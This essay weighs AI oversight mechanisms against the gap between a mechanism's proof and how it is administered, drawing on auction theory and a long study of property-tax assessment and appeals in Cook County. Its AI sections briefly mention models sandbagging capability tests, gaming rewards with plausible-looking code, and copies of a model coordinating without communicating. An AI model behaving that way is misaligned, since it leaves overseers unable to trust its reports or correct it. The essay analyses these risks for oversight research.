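# Discounting AI oversight mechanisms for the gap between design and administration

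## Mechanisms, their guarantees and the people who run them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own aims and know things the rule-writer doesn't. Its subjects include auctions, taxes, voting procedures and insurance contracts. In the last few years researchers have applied its methods to artificial intelligence, and several proposals for keeping AI systems under human supervision now rest on them. These proposals often include a proof that honest behaviour is in the participants' interest. Before anyone has run the mechanism, someone at an AI company or in a government office must decide how far to rely on it.

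Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a weak AI system that monitors a stronger one, when either may have a bias that the human in charge doesn't know. They construct a menu of reward schedules and prove that, whatever the biases, the monitor does best by picking a schedule under which the stronger system does best by taking the action the human wants. This would solve a large part of the problem of supervising AI if it carried over to practice, but they don't claim that it does. They call their setting oversimplified and hope that it will lead to empirical work.

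AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system does and reports, and of correcting or restricting the system when the checks find a problem. This is easy when a person can judge the answer by looking at it, and hard when the system has information its overseer lacks. Someone who asks for a long computer program and can't follow all of the code must rely partly on the system's own description of it. Rewarding programs that look correct then gives the system a reason to make them look correct, whether or not they are. Developers also learn what a system can do only by testing it after training, and Bergemann and colleagues cite models that deliberately underperformed on such tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, the overseer needs information that only the system has and that the system may gain by withholding.

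Economists have long studied this situation among people. For example, a seller doesn't know what buyers would pay, and an insurer doesn't know which claimants are really ill.

### Why honesty pays in a second-price auction

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field of mechanism design, described a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages, perhaps to a central office, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what.

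The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a piano at 10, 7 and 4. If they all bid their true values, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while the other two get and pay nothing.

The bidder who values the piano at 10 can't do better by changing her bid. She pays 7 whether she bids 8, 10 or 50, and if she bids below 7 she loses the piano and her gain of 3. The bidder who values it at 4 can't do better either, because he can win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 4 to him. The middle bidder is the most instructive, because she might win or lose depending on what the others bid. The table gives her gain for several of her bids and several values of the highest rival bid.

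| Highest rival bid | She bids 7, her true value | She bids 9 | She bids 4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 8 | 0 (loses) | −1 (wins, pays 8) | 0 (loses) |
| 5 | 2 (wins, pays 5) | 2 (wins, pays 5) | 0 (loses) |
| 3 | 4 (wins, pays 3) | 4 (wins, pays 3) | 4 (wins, pays 3) |

No other bid beats the honest one in any row, and in two rows another bid does worse. If a bidder with value *v* wins against a highest rival bid of *m*, she gains *v* − *m*, which doesn't depend on her own bid. Her bid affects only whether she wins. She wants to win when *m* is below *v* and lose when it is above, and bidding exactly *v* achieves both. Bidding one's true value is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that is best for a participant whatever the others do. If the winner had paid her own bid instead, the bidder with value 10 would have wanted to bid just over 7, but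 would have had to guess that the highest rival bid was 7.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly, given the mechanism's assumptions. Many rules that look fair fail this test. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mediator between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, all equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. The mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If a seller whose true value is 0 reports it honestly, the price will be 10 or 50, so his expected profit is 30. If he claims 80, he has an even chance of selling at 90, so his expected profit is 45 and he does better by lying.

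Myerson repairs the rule by making the lie less profitable. When exactly one trader reports being eager to deal, the trade goes ahead only five times in six, at a price that leaves the eager trader a profit of 20. The seller now makes 33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has nothing to gain by lying. But on average, one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. No incentive-compatible rule for this case can do better.

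### The operator behind the proof

A general result called the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, underlies this example. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, even one in which participants lie, some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcomes with everybody telling the truth. Incentive-compatible means that no participant gains by lying when the others are honest. In Myerson's proof, a mediator collects the true information, works out the lies each person would have told under the old rules, and applies those rules to the lies. If someone could gain by deceiving the mediator, they could also have gained by telling a different lie in the original mechanism, so the original pattern wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Theorists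 can therefore confine their search to incentive-compatible mechanisms.

Myerson assumes a "trustworthy central mediator" who takes reports in confidence and then follows the plan. Real mechanisms are run by an operator, which may be a person, office, company or program, and the principle holds when that operator is committed to the rule. An auctioneer who has opened the envelopes and seen bids of 10 and 7 could invent a bid of 9.90 and charge the winner that amount. A bidder who expects this will bid less than 10, and the argument of the previous pages no longer applies to her.

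Commitment can also fail less obviously, when an operator follows today's rule exactly but remains free to choose tomorrow's. Doval and Skreta (2018) study this case in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*. A buyer who honestly reports what she would pay tells the seller what to charge next time, so she may misreport now. The usual revelation principle no longer holds, and Doval and Skreta prove a different one, in which the amount the operator learns is part of the design. AI developers seem to be in this position. They test a model, find out what it can do, and then decide on its permissions and its next round of training. It is hard to see how a developer could bind itself never to use what it had learned. Bergemann and colleagues nonetheless assume, like most of the field, that the designer commits to the mechanism.

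### What a guarantee leaves to administration

A guarantee is a proved statement that a mechanism gives a good result *if* listed premises hold. The proof secures the step from premises to result and leaves the premises where they were. Some of them concern the participants, such as the premise that each bidder knows what the piano is worth to her. Others are somebody's job. For the second-price auction to sell the piano to the person who values it most, at a reasonable price, someone has to see to it that:

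- bids reach the auctioneer on time and unaltered;
- enough bidders turn up, and they don't coordinate (if the bidder at 7 agrees to stay at home, the price falls to 4, and the two can share the saving);
- bidders understand that shading their bids gains them nothing;
- the winner pays, and the losers don't get the item by some other route;
- the auctioneer charges the second-highest bid that anyone really made;
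- a bidder whose bid a clerk has copied wrongly can get the mistake put right, with or without a lawyer.

The AI result described earlier also depends on several conditions. The weak monitor must be able to observe the stronger system's bias, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The rewards must arrive as announced. A system may hide an ability it has, but it must be unable to fake one it lacks, which depends on how well the tests are built.

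Administration is the work of running a mechanism: measuring, enrolling, judging, enforcing, correcting errors and following the stated rule. Hurwicz (2007) devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, to this subject. He argued that even an equilibrium needs enforcement. Economists commonly held that it doesn't, because nobody gains by departing from it. Hurwicz replied that this compares only the legal moves with one another, while people actually play what he called the "true game", where they can also break the rules and consequences follow only if someone brings them about. His example was a pension law. The law settles who should receive what, but an agency must then check the applicants, work out the amounts and collect the money. He said that "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia" if that work is impossible or costs too much.

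The administrative gap is the difference between what a mechanism achieves when its premises hold and what it achieves in practice. Someone judging an untried mechanism can't observe this gap, so they have to apply a discount, which is a reduction in their trust in the mechanism or in the benefit they expect from it.

### Design errors, administrative failures and gaming

Mechanisms also go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with administration, and mixing these up would spoil any estimate of the discount.

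A design error means that the theorem is wrong or that it aims at the wrong goal. A mediator who adopted the halfway price and claimed that honesty was the best strategy would be making a mathematical mistake. Errors of aim are harder to spot. In *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, Klemperer (2002), an Oxford economist who advised the British government on its sale of mobile-phone licences, discusses a much-admired theorem that open, ascending auctions raise more money than sealed-bid ones when the bidders' information is correlated. According to calculations he reports, this effect might explain why a licence auction earned 640 euros per inhabitant instead of 650. The European auctions of 2000 earned between 20 and 650. A designer who built an auction around the theorem would have focused on the wrong thing, even though the theorem is correct.

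In an administrative failure, the theorem is correct, but the way the mechanism is run makes one of its premises false. Myerson's repaired rule, for example, works only if the two traders report to the mediator separately. Suppose an assistant tells the seller that the buyer has already reported a value of 100. The rules haven't changed, but a seller whose own value is 0 now gets 50 by being honest and 66.67 on average by claiming 80.

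Participants can game a mechanism without breaking its rules and without any lapse by the operator. In the piano auction, the bidder who values the piano at 7 could always bid 20. The other two could then win only by paying 20, so they bid nothing, and she gets the piano for free although someone else values it more. This is also an equilibrium, since neither rival gains by changing a bid alone. The proof established that honest bidding is as good as anything else for each bidder, but this doesn't rule out bidders settling into some other pattern. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys Russian work on the control of organisations, in which a mechanism can be scored by its best equilibrium or by its worst. The second-price auction is excellent by the first measure but does badly by the second, because the seller can end up with nothing for the piano.

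These failures need different repairs. A theorist can correct a design error on paper. Gaming requires a change to the rule, and participants then look for new ways to exploit it. Fixing administrative failures takes staff, money or legal authority, and these are the failures that matter to someone who has already verified the proof.

Some failures are hard to classify. Suppose an auction's written rules don't require a deposit. The bidder who values the piano at 4 bids 20, wins at a price of 10 and leaves without paying. He has lost nothing, and for a while he held a free chance to resell at a profit. The auctioneer has to go down the list of bids or start again, as happened when Australia sold satellite-television licences in 1993. This can be called a design error, because the rules lacked a clause they needed, but it can equally be called an administrative failure, because the proof assumes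 that the winner pays and nobody made him pay. The definitions favour the administrative label, because the theorem is still true, its goal was sensible, and a premise turned out false in practice. But a mechanism is a set of rules for what participants do, and defaulting is something they do, so rules without a clause on default look unfinished.

The useful test for an untried proposal is whether its proof covers default. If it doesn't, administrators have to collect the money, and the discount should include the risk that they fail to. If the proof does cover default but the penalty in it is too small, the designer is at fault. It also helps to apply the test consistently, because an analyst who blames every missing clause on administration will find large administrative gaps everywhere.

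Some would go further and say that every administrative failure is just an incomplete design. If winners default, the designer should have anticipated it. Klemperer comes close to this view when he criticizes economists who excuse their failures by saying that the bureaucrats didn't do exactly as recommended. He compares good practice to that of doctors, who must allow for patients who don't take all their pills. With Hurwicz's true game, a designer can even do this formally, by listing the illegal moves alongside the legal ones and designing for all of them.

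This seems right as advice to designers, but it is of little use to someone evaluating a proposal. The proof she has covers the smaller game, and if the rest is missing, renaming it doesn't supply it. There is also the problem that gave Hurwicz his title. A rule about deposits needs someone to collect them, the collectors need inspectors, and the inspectors need someone to watch them. No finite set of rules can enforce itself at every level. Hurwicz didn't think this hopeless. Sometimes a physical device enforces a rule, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and sometimes officials are honest and keep those below them honest too. But one has to examine an office to learn how often it has such officials. Some failures involve no missing clause, as when a clerk has a clear instruction and doesn't follow it.

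### Mechanisms that need less knowledge

Theorists themselves have tried to rely on fewer premises. In 1987 Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auctions, objected that game theorists assumed too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In a passage quoted in *Robust Virtual Implementation* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2013), he accepts that the rules of trade may be common knowledge but doubts that one player's estimate of another's preferences ever is. He thought the theory would come closer to reality only through "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions".

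The second-price auction does well by this standard. A bidder needs no opinion about her rivals, and the seller needs no estimate of anybody's value. A 1988 mechanism by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean is at the other extreme. It lets a seller extract the bidders' entire gain, but it requires the seller to know a great deal about them. As Artemov and colleagues explain, it works because in the model the designer can infer what people want from what they believe about one another. Bergemann and colleagues offer their result on AI systems that report on each other as a similar benchmark, and they remark that the result's dependence on fine details of belief may be a reason to look for more robust mechanisms.

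Robust mechanism design is the search for mechanisms that depend less on assumptions about what participants believe and what the designer knows. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, started from the criticism that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge", and studied mechanisms for participants with a much wider range of possible beliefs. Carroll's (2018) survey, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, covers work on incentives for designers who don't fully know the environment. Much of this work judges a mechanism by its worst case over a whole class of environments. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) objects that running a mechanism generates information that may undermine the reason for choosing it. An operator who chose a cautious rule out of ignorance knows more after a year of reports and has a reason to change the rule, which makes it harder to commit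 to.

All this work reduces how much people need to know, but an auction can be robust in Wilson's sense and still have winners who don't pay. Novikov lists the simplicity of mechanisms and the credibility of the designer as further lines of research from the past twenty years, so theory has moved somewhat closer to the problems of administration. It does not replace examining how a mechanism is run in practice.

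### Three proposals for AI and two older fields

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The system the judge favours earns the reward. Supporters hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, so that the honest side tends to win.

In rewarded honest reporting, an AI system or a person receives a reward set by a formula that gives truthful reports the highest expected score. When nobody can check whether a report is true, the formula can compare it with another party's report, which is called peer scoring.

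In market-based audits, private firms compete to inspect AI developers, and customers, insurers or regulators act on the findings. The auditors' incentives depend largely on who pays them.

None of these has been administered for decades, but property taxes and auctions have. Both start from simple rules. Owners pay a fixed share of what their property is worth, and sellers sell to the highest bidder. In both, the operator depends on facts that other people know better. Both also leave records that let outsiders compare the rule with the result. When a house sells, its price shows how far off the assessor was, and when a winning bidder defaults, the seller usually has to hold another sale. Auction theory is also among the strongest in economics, so an auction's failure is hard to blame on weak mathematics.

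AI oversight may prove easier or harder than the comparison with tax offices and auctions suggests. A program can apply a rule repeatedly without getting tired or doing a friend a favour, so some of the failures of tax offices may have no counterpart in AI oversight. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI systems need not cost money and have no upper limit, whereas an auctioneer can't fine a bankrupt bidder. On the other hand, everyone understands what it means for a bidder to value a piano at 10, but it remains unclear what an AI system wants, or whether "wants" is more than shorthand for consistent behaviour. Copies of one model may also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike, and the systems under supervision become more capable each year.

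AI oversight may differ most sharply from a property tax in who fills each role. One company can write the oversight rule, run it, and train the systems subject to it, which shapes their preferences. With a property tax, a legislature sets the rate and an assessor values the house, but neither gave the owner her preferences.

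## How property tax assessment fails at measurement and at appeal

A property tax bill is a fixed rate times the property's value. American local governments raise roughly 500 billion dollars a year this way, and Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, finds it surprising that scholars have paid so little attention to the valuations. Sales tax is charged on a price that a buyer has just agreed to pay, but most homes don't sell in a given year, so an official called the assessor has to estimate what each would sell for. This is proxy measurement, in which a rule depends on a quantity that nobody can observe and someone estimates it from poor or old data.

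When a home does sell, the standard check on the estimate is the sales ratio, which is the home's assessed value divided by its sale price. The legal target is 10% in Chicago, 50% in Detroit and 100% in many other places. The level hardly matters, because a town with low assessments can charge a higher rate, but cheap and expensive homes in the same town should have the same ratio. If cheap homes have higher ratios, assessments are regressive, and the tax takes a larger share of a cheap home's value than of an expensive one's, even though the official rate is the same for every owner.

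### Why averaging overtaxes cheap homes

An assessor's file typically lists a home's age, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. It has little information about the state of repair and almost none about the interior, which American assessors can't inspect without permission. Buyers see the interior before they make an offer, and owners know it better still. Some economists would have owners declare their homes' values themselves, but an ordinary assessor works from the file and gives each home roughly the average price of the homes that match it, a method Berry calls conditional averaging.

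Suppose two homes have identical entries in the assessor's file, but one has damp walls and would sell for $100,000, while the other has a new kitchen and would sell for $300,000. The assessor values both at $200,000. At a tax rate of 2%, each owner pays $4,000, which is 4% of the first home's price and 1.33% of the second's. Correct values would have produced bills of $2,000 and $6,000. The town collects $8,000 either way, so the error doesn't show up in its accounts.

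If the assessor in this example must give both homes the same value, 200,000 minimises her expected squared error, so she hasn't been careless. A lower value would help the first owner but make the second valuation even worse.

A better file reduces the problem but does not remove it. A home's price is *p* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the part that the file predicts and *u* is an unrelated remainder. If the assessor sets the assessment at *x*, the best-fitting line of assessments against prices has a slope of Var(*x*) / Var(*p*), which is the share of the variation in prices that the file explains. If that share is 80% and the average home costs 300,000 dollars, homes that sell for 100,000 will carry assessments of about 140,000, and homes that sell for 500,000 about 460,000. The owners of the cheaper homes then pay 52% more in tax per dollar of price.

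Some common practices make assessments less accurate than they need to be. Assessors adjust for neighbourhood, but they often use boundaries drawn arbitrarily or for another purpose, so one "neighbourhood" contains very different streets. They also tend to apply a single price trend to a whole city, so when prices in poor districts fall faster than the trend, homes there are over-assessed.

### Twenty-six million sales and the problem of luck

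Berry compared assessments with prices in 26 million American home sales from 2007 to 2017. Within a jurisdiction, assessments relative to price were about twice as high for the cheapest tenth of homes as for the most expensive tenth. The pattern appeared throughout the country and in most individual jurisdictions. Appeals, legal limits on assessments and the separate treatment of condominiums didn't explain it, and he attributes it largely to the limits of assessors' data and models.

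Sale prices partly reflect luck, which complicates any study of this kind. One owner has to sell in a hurry, while another finds two buyers who both love the garden. Suppose an assessor knows every home's true value *v* exactly, and that prices are *p* = *v* + *e*, where *e* is luck. The slope of assessments against prices is then Var(*v*) / Var(*p*), which is again below one. Homes that sold cheaply through bad luck look over-assessed, so a perfect assessor looks regressive. Assessors missing defects such as damp walls can produce the same graph as luck in sale prices, so the graph alone can't distinguish the two.

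Berry replies that luck in sale prices is too small to explain the regressivity. He estimates that when a home's price is 10% higher, its effective tax rate is about 3.7% lower. For luck alone to produce that figure, with every assessment perfect, it would have to account for about 37% of the variation in log prices within a jurisdiction. That is hard to believe when buyers usually have an agent, a survey and a lender's valuation. Berry also found higher assessment levels in neighbourhoods where the Census records lower home values. Luck explains this less well, because one hurried seller has little effect on the median for a whole neighbourhood. He cites a national study by Amornsiripanitch (2021) that corrects for noise by a different statistical method and also identifies assessors' errors as a primary cause. Some of the twofold gap is probably noise, but the claim that regressivity is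 only an illusion looks wrong.

Avenancio-León and Howard, in *The Assessment Gap* (2022), found that African American homeowners have higher assessments relative to sale prices. Amornsiripanitch found no such over-assessment on average after accounting for the price of the home. Both results can be true if assessors overvalue cheap homes of every kind and Black owners more often have cheap homes. Black owners would then pay too much even though assessors treat equally priced homes alike. Valuing cheap homes more accurately would close a gap that arises this way, but not the gap between neighbours that Avenancio-León and Howard found in appeals.

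### Old values in Detroit and New Orleans

Conditional averaging produces errors even with current data, and many assessors don't have current data. Home prices in Detroit collapsed in the recession that began in 2007, but assessments stayed high. Berry cites research by Hodge and colleagues (2017), which found that the average home sold there in 2010 was assessed at 11 times its price. In the cheapest fifth, the average home sold for $1,700 and was assessed at $41,000. In the most expensive fifth, assessments were about twice the price. All the valuations were out of date, but prices had fallen furthest in the poorest districts, so the delay hurt people there most.

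Under Michigan law, a county can take a home whose owner doesn't pay the property tax, so these errors could lead to people losing their homes. *Value judgment*, in the University of Chicago Magazine, reports that about 100,000 properties in the Detroit area went through tax foreclosure between 2011 and 2015, and that Berry and the legal scholar Bernadette Atuahene estimate that flawed assessments caused a tenth of these. Strict enforcement, usually a virtue in a mechanism, increased the damage from bad measurement here. The city began a full reassessment in 2014 and put it into effect in 2017, which reduced over-assessment but left assessments regressive.

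Louisiana's legislative auditor found that the New Orleans assessor had failed to reassess 18% of the properties due for fiscal year 2020, and that more than a quarter of the city's properties had gone four years without a new value. Prices were rising, and when a home gains value but its assessment stays the same, the owner's effective tax rate falls without legislators having voted for it. Local journalists and campaigners argued that the skipped properties were mostly in affluent neighbourhoods.

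New York City's data show a similar pattern, but there it comes from state law rather than administrative failure. The law forbids the city to raise the assessment of a one- to three-family house by more than 6% in a year or 20% in five years, however fast its price rises. A city commission reported in 2020 that the median sales ratio for these houses was 2.1% in Manhattan, where prices had boomed, and 5.2% in Staten Island, where they had risen slowly. An assessor who estimated every price perfectly would still have to produce those ratios. The legislature chose to protect owners from sudden increases and accepted, or overlooked, the unequal treatment that resulted. One can object to that policy, but anyone who counts its effects as administrative failure will overestimate how badly assessors do their job. Eighteen states have limits of this kind.

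### Who appeals in Cook County

Mistakes in valuation would matter less if owners could get them corrected on appeal. Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, has one of the busiest and best-documented appeal systems in the United States. The assessor revalues a third of the county each year and mails out the new values. An owner then has a month to appeal to the assessor (Pappas 2025, *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*). After the assessor certifies the revised values, the owner has another month to appeal to the Board of Review, a separate office run by three elected commissioners. Owners who still disagree can go to a state board or to court, where cases can take years.

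Local governments in Illinois decide how much money they need, and the tax rate is that amount divided by the total assessed value, so if one owner pays less, the others pay more. In a town that must raise 8,000 dollars from the same two homes, the owner of the 300,000-dollar home appeals and gets his assessment cut from 200,000 to 160,000 dollars. The rate rises to 2.22%, so he pays 3,556 dollars and the owner of the 100,000-dollar home, who didn't appeal, pays 4,444.

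An owner may already be under-assessed when he files an appeal. Owners have no reason to complain that their assessments are too low, so appeals correct only over-assessments, and only for owners who file. Even a board that decided every appeal correctly would leave the under-assessments in place.

Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often. Ross (2017), cited by Berry, found that appeals made Cook County's assessments more regressive from 2003 to 2015. An independent, county-commissioned study reached the same conclusion for 2014 to 2016. ProPublica reported in February 2018 that owners of homes worth more than a million dollars were twice as likely to appeal as owners of homes worth less than half a million. By then, the assessor's office had been pointing to the appeals system for months as the remedy for any flawed valuation.

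Maria Pappas, the county treasurer, later examined more than two million appeals from 2021 to 2023. Homeowners contested 46% of their assessments in areas with household incomes of $150,000 or more, and 11% in areas with incomes below $50,000. She estimated that appeals, including those by businesses, raised homeowners' bills by 5.2% in the richest areas and 9.8% in the poorest, compared with what they would have been without any appeals. Appeals raised bills by 22.8% in one part of Gage Park, a mostly Latino neighbourhood where 5% of homeowners appealed, and by 14.4% in a richer part of North Center, where more than 60% appealed.

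Some of this difference may arise because, as Pappas notes, the 2021 reassessment of Chicago lowered many values in poorer areas, which gave owners there less reason to appeal. Income doesn't explain all of it either, because homeowners in Black and Latino neighbourhoods appealed less than those in white neighbourhoods with similar incomes. Avenancio-León and Howard found that, within the same neighbourhood, Black and Hispanic owners in Cook County were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and got smaller reductions when they won.

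Access to correction is unequal, because the people who get errors fixed are mainly those with the money or skill to contest them. For homeowners, money for a lawyer may matter less than skill. Filing is free, and the Cook County Board of Review (2023) reported that homeowners who filed without an attorney won reductions more often than those who had one. The obstacle seems to come earlier, in knowing that an appeal is possible and getting through the forms. In *Appealing to Reason* (2026), Impact for Equity found that most application materials exist only in English, that the online system doesn't work well on a phone, and that an owner who breaks a vaguely worded rule can have the appeal dismissed.

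### Businesses, their appraisers and the Board of Review

The largest sums involve commercial property. From 2021 to 2023, according to Pappas, businesses won reductions of nearly 25.5 billion dollars in assessed value, compared with 2.8 billion for homeowners. Businesses saved about 3.3 billion dollars in tax, or 12.5% of their bills, while homeowners paid 1.9 billion more, an increase of 6.9%. Special development districts lost the other 1.4 billion in revenue. The Board of Review granted more than two thirds of the business reductions.

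These figures measure the size of the changes made on appeal, not how much of that change was wrong. Reductions rose at a time when the assessor had sharply increased the initial values of businesses. If those values were too high, the board was right to reduce them, and homeowners should have carried the 1.9 billion dollar burden from the start.

In its annual report, the Cook County Board of Review (2026) describes itself as a quasi-judicial body that weighs evidence and is legally required to correct the assessor's values. In an earlier report, the board argues that it considers each appeal individually and often has more accurate data about a commercial building, whereas the assessor values 1.8 million properties with statistical models. In the townships that report covers, the board cut commercial assessments by 17% and granted reductions in 30% of commercial appeals.

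The board has a statistical point, because a model that averages over similar buildings will overvalue some of them, and a building's own rents and vacancies are better evidence than the average. But the owner supplies that evidence and wants a low valuation. Commercial owners also hire private appraisers to estimate what a building would sell for and submit the appraisals to support their appeals, much as a company pays for its own audit.

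*New Analysis Finds Commercial Appeals Often Underestimate Market Value* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2025) compared 60 appraisals that owners had submitted to the office with sales of the same properties up to three years later. The median appraisal was 62% of the sale price. For each of the three firms with the most appraisals in the sample, at least half of the appraisals were below 60% of the sale price.

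The Real Deal's *Cook County Assessor slams commercial appraisers* (2025) describes a small sample of sixty buildings, all of which sold for more than two million dollars. Some may have gained value between the appraisal and the sale, perhaps because an owner renovated them. The office that did the count was also a party to the dispute, and a representative of Chicago's office-building owners said in late 2024 that the assessor was ignoring the pandemic's effect on the market. Still, random error would have put some appraisals far too high and others far too low, with a median near the sale price. A median of 62% needs another explanation, and rising prices could provide it only if they rose very steeply over the three years.

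A broader study by Josh Myers Valuation Solutions, a consultancy that the county hired, compared commercial valuations from 2020 to 2022 with sale prices. It found that suburban commercial property was undervalued by more than industry standards allow, and criticised both offices for using inconsistent methods and failing to share data, according to The Real Deal (2024). After appeals, industrial buildings in the northern suburbs were typically assessed at two thirds of market value. This comparison with sales is better evidence against the board than the size of its reductions, because a board that only corrected excessive values would have left them close to sale prices. The board's commissioners welcomed the study in a joint statement that Cook County published, and promised to help the other offices obtain data.

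### The valuation model that the assessor's office left unused

All the failures so far could happen in an office that was trying hard. In the 2010s, reporters accused the Cook County assessor's office of having a better way to value homes and not using it, which would be worse. The assessor, Joseph Berrios, also chaired the county's Democratic Party.

In 2009 his predecessor, James Houlihan, asked the MacArthur Foundation for help making assessments less regressive. The foundation paid for a new statistical model, which Berry and the consultant Robert Weissbourd developed with staff of the Cook County Assessor's Office. On 9 July 2015 the office announced that it "has implemented" the model. The office's *Cook County Assessor Berrios Implements New State of the Art Residential Assessment* (2015) credits the model with a 50% gain in accuracy and a 25% improvement in measures of equity, and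 quotes Berry praising the result.

Journalists at the *Chicago Tribune* then analysed the assessments for that year and found that they didn't look like the new model's output. According to ProPublica, officials said in August 2016 that they were using the new model together with the old one, but wouldn't say how. In September, after the reporters had obtained the computer code and pointed out errors in how the office had run it, officials said that they hadn't implemented the model because it had "issues". By the summer of 2017, the office was telling county commissioners that the model was unfit even for "somewhat primary use". Berry later told the *University of Chicago Magazine* that he had looked at the code the office was using to value homes and recognised the old model.

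The office said in its defence that it had warned the developers about flaws before the announcement. It produced three emails, but one wasn't about the model and the other two came from 2012 and 2013, when the work was still under way. Weissbourd produced dozens more showing that the team had resolved those problems. Two weeks before the announcement, the office's head of residential valuation had written to ask him for feedback and for quotations to include in it.

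The central claim is well established. The office told the public it was using a model that had done better on every standard measure in the office's own tests, and it later admitted that it wasn't. The case doesn't depend on Berry, who was not a neutral witness because he had built the model and was working with the newspaper. The independent 2018 study, commissioned by a political ally of Berrios, also found the office still relying on outdated methods.

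The motive is less clear. Berry suspects that accurate values would have raised taxes in wealthy parts of the city, which would have been awkward for an elected official. The *Tribune* reported that Berrios got more than half of his campaign contributions from the property tax appeal industry, which benefits when owners have reason to appeal. Neither shows why the office made the decision, and it may have muddled its first run of a difficult program and quietly given up.

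The new model might not have helped much even if the office had used it. According to ProPublica's account of the 2018 study, staff changed more than 90% of the existing models' values before any homeowner saw them, through an opaque process that included "hand reviews". The reporters found the opposite problem in commercial property, where the office's first-pass values under Berrios were identical over two reassessments for 67% of the parcels they examined. Experts told them this would be nearly impossible if anyone had done the reassessments, according to ProPublica's methodology.

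The study also accused the office of sales chasing, which means changing a recently sold home's assessment to match its price. The office's lawyer denied it. Sales chasing makes assessments look more accurate than they are. Suppose a home assessed at 200,000 dollars sells for 100,000, and staff then lower its assessment to 100,000. Its sales ratio becomes perfect, while an identical home next door that hasn't sold stays at 200,000. Outsiders can check only the homes that sold. If the office did this, the true regressivity under Berrios was worse than the published estimates. One of these estimates, in a summary that Capitol Fax (2018) reproduced, is that regressive assessments shifted 2.2 billion dollars of tax between Chicago homeowners from 2011 to 2015.

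The office did adopt a new residential model for Chicago's 2018 reassessment, with help from outside experts and the county, according to the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Assessor's Office releases improved residential assessment model used for 2018 Triennial Reassessment*. But Berrios lost the Democratic primary that March to Fritz Kaegi, an asset manager who had promised to fix the assessments.

### What reform changed

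In September 2025, Berry published an evaluation of Kaegi's record from 2019 to 2024. The Cook County Assessor's Office reports in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) that the evaluation found the office had "dramatically reduced" regressivity and that owners of homes in every price group now paid within 10% of their correct share of the tax. The office is an interested party, but it neither commissioned nor funded the evaluation, which used public data. The Real Deal (2025) also reported that assessments had met industry fairness standards for the first time in years.

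The $1.9 billion in the office's headline needs more care, because it has been described in two ways and both depend on an estimate of what bills would have been under different assessments. The office describes it as what the cheaper 70% of homes have saved compared with the previous administration, while The Real Deal describes it as the amount the old system shifted onto those homes from 2010 to 2018.

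The change in the ratios is more important for judging administrative gaps. Most of the measured regressivity went away within about six years, even though the tax rule, the county and its housing stayed the same and assessors still couldn't see inside the homes. Berry suggested in 2021 that some regressivity may be unavoidable while buyers can see things that assessors can't. That is still true, but Cook County's experience suggests that the unavoidable part is much smaller than the gap a badly run office produces.

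Berry's evaluation found that the office still valued homes below their sale prices. Uniform undervaluation doesn't shift taxes among homeowners, because the tax rate adjusts, but undervaluing homes more than businesses would shift some of the tax burden to businesses. Figures for 2023 from Berry's research centre, which Pappas cites, showed that assessment ratios also still varied more among similar properties than industry standards allow. In 2024 the *Tribune* and the Illinois Answers Project found that the assessor had missed 444 million dollars of potential increases in taxable value on properties with major construction or renovation, an error that even a good valuation model can't prevent if the office doesn't know about the work.

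Better valuations also did not reduce the number of appeals. Impact for Equity reports that the Board of Review handled more than 273,000 for tax year 2024 and more than 290,000 for 2025. Some owners were reacting to large bills and others appeal every year, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how accurate the assessments are.

The reform's more serious limit was that the assessor controlled only the first stage. His 2024 reassessment of Chicago lowered homeowners' share of assessed value from 51% to 49%, but appeals then raised it again, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Chicago Homeowners See Tax Burden Increase After Appeals Conclude* (2025). Berry's evaluation concluded that the board had granted enough commercial appeals to undo the assessor's changes and shift 3 to 4% of the tax base onto homes each year.

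Results improved somewhat in the next round, which covered the northern suburbs. The board cut commercial values there by 14% in 2025, compared with 20% at the previous reassessment in 2022. Homes' share of the tax base rose by two percentage points during the reassessment and appeals, half as much as three years earlier. *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2026) attributes this partly to greater agreement between the two offices, which had begun to follow the 2024 study's recommendations on sharing data and methods. Assessor's staff also defended their values in person for 14 large properties, most of them data centres. The board left four unchanged and cut another four by less than 25%.

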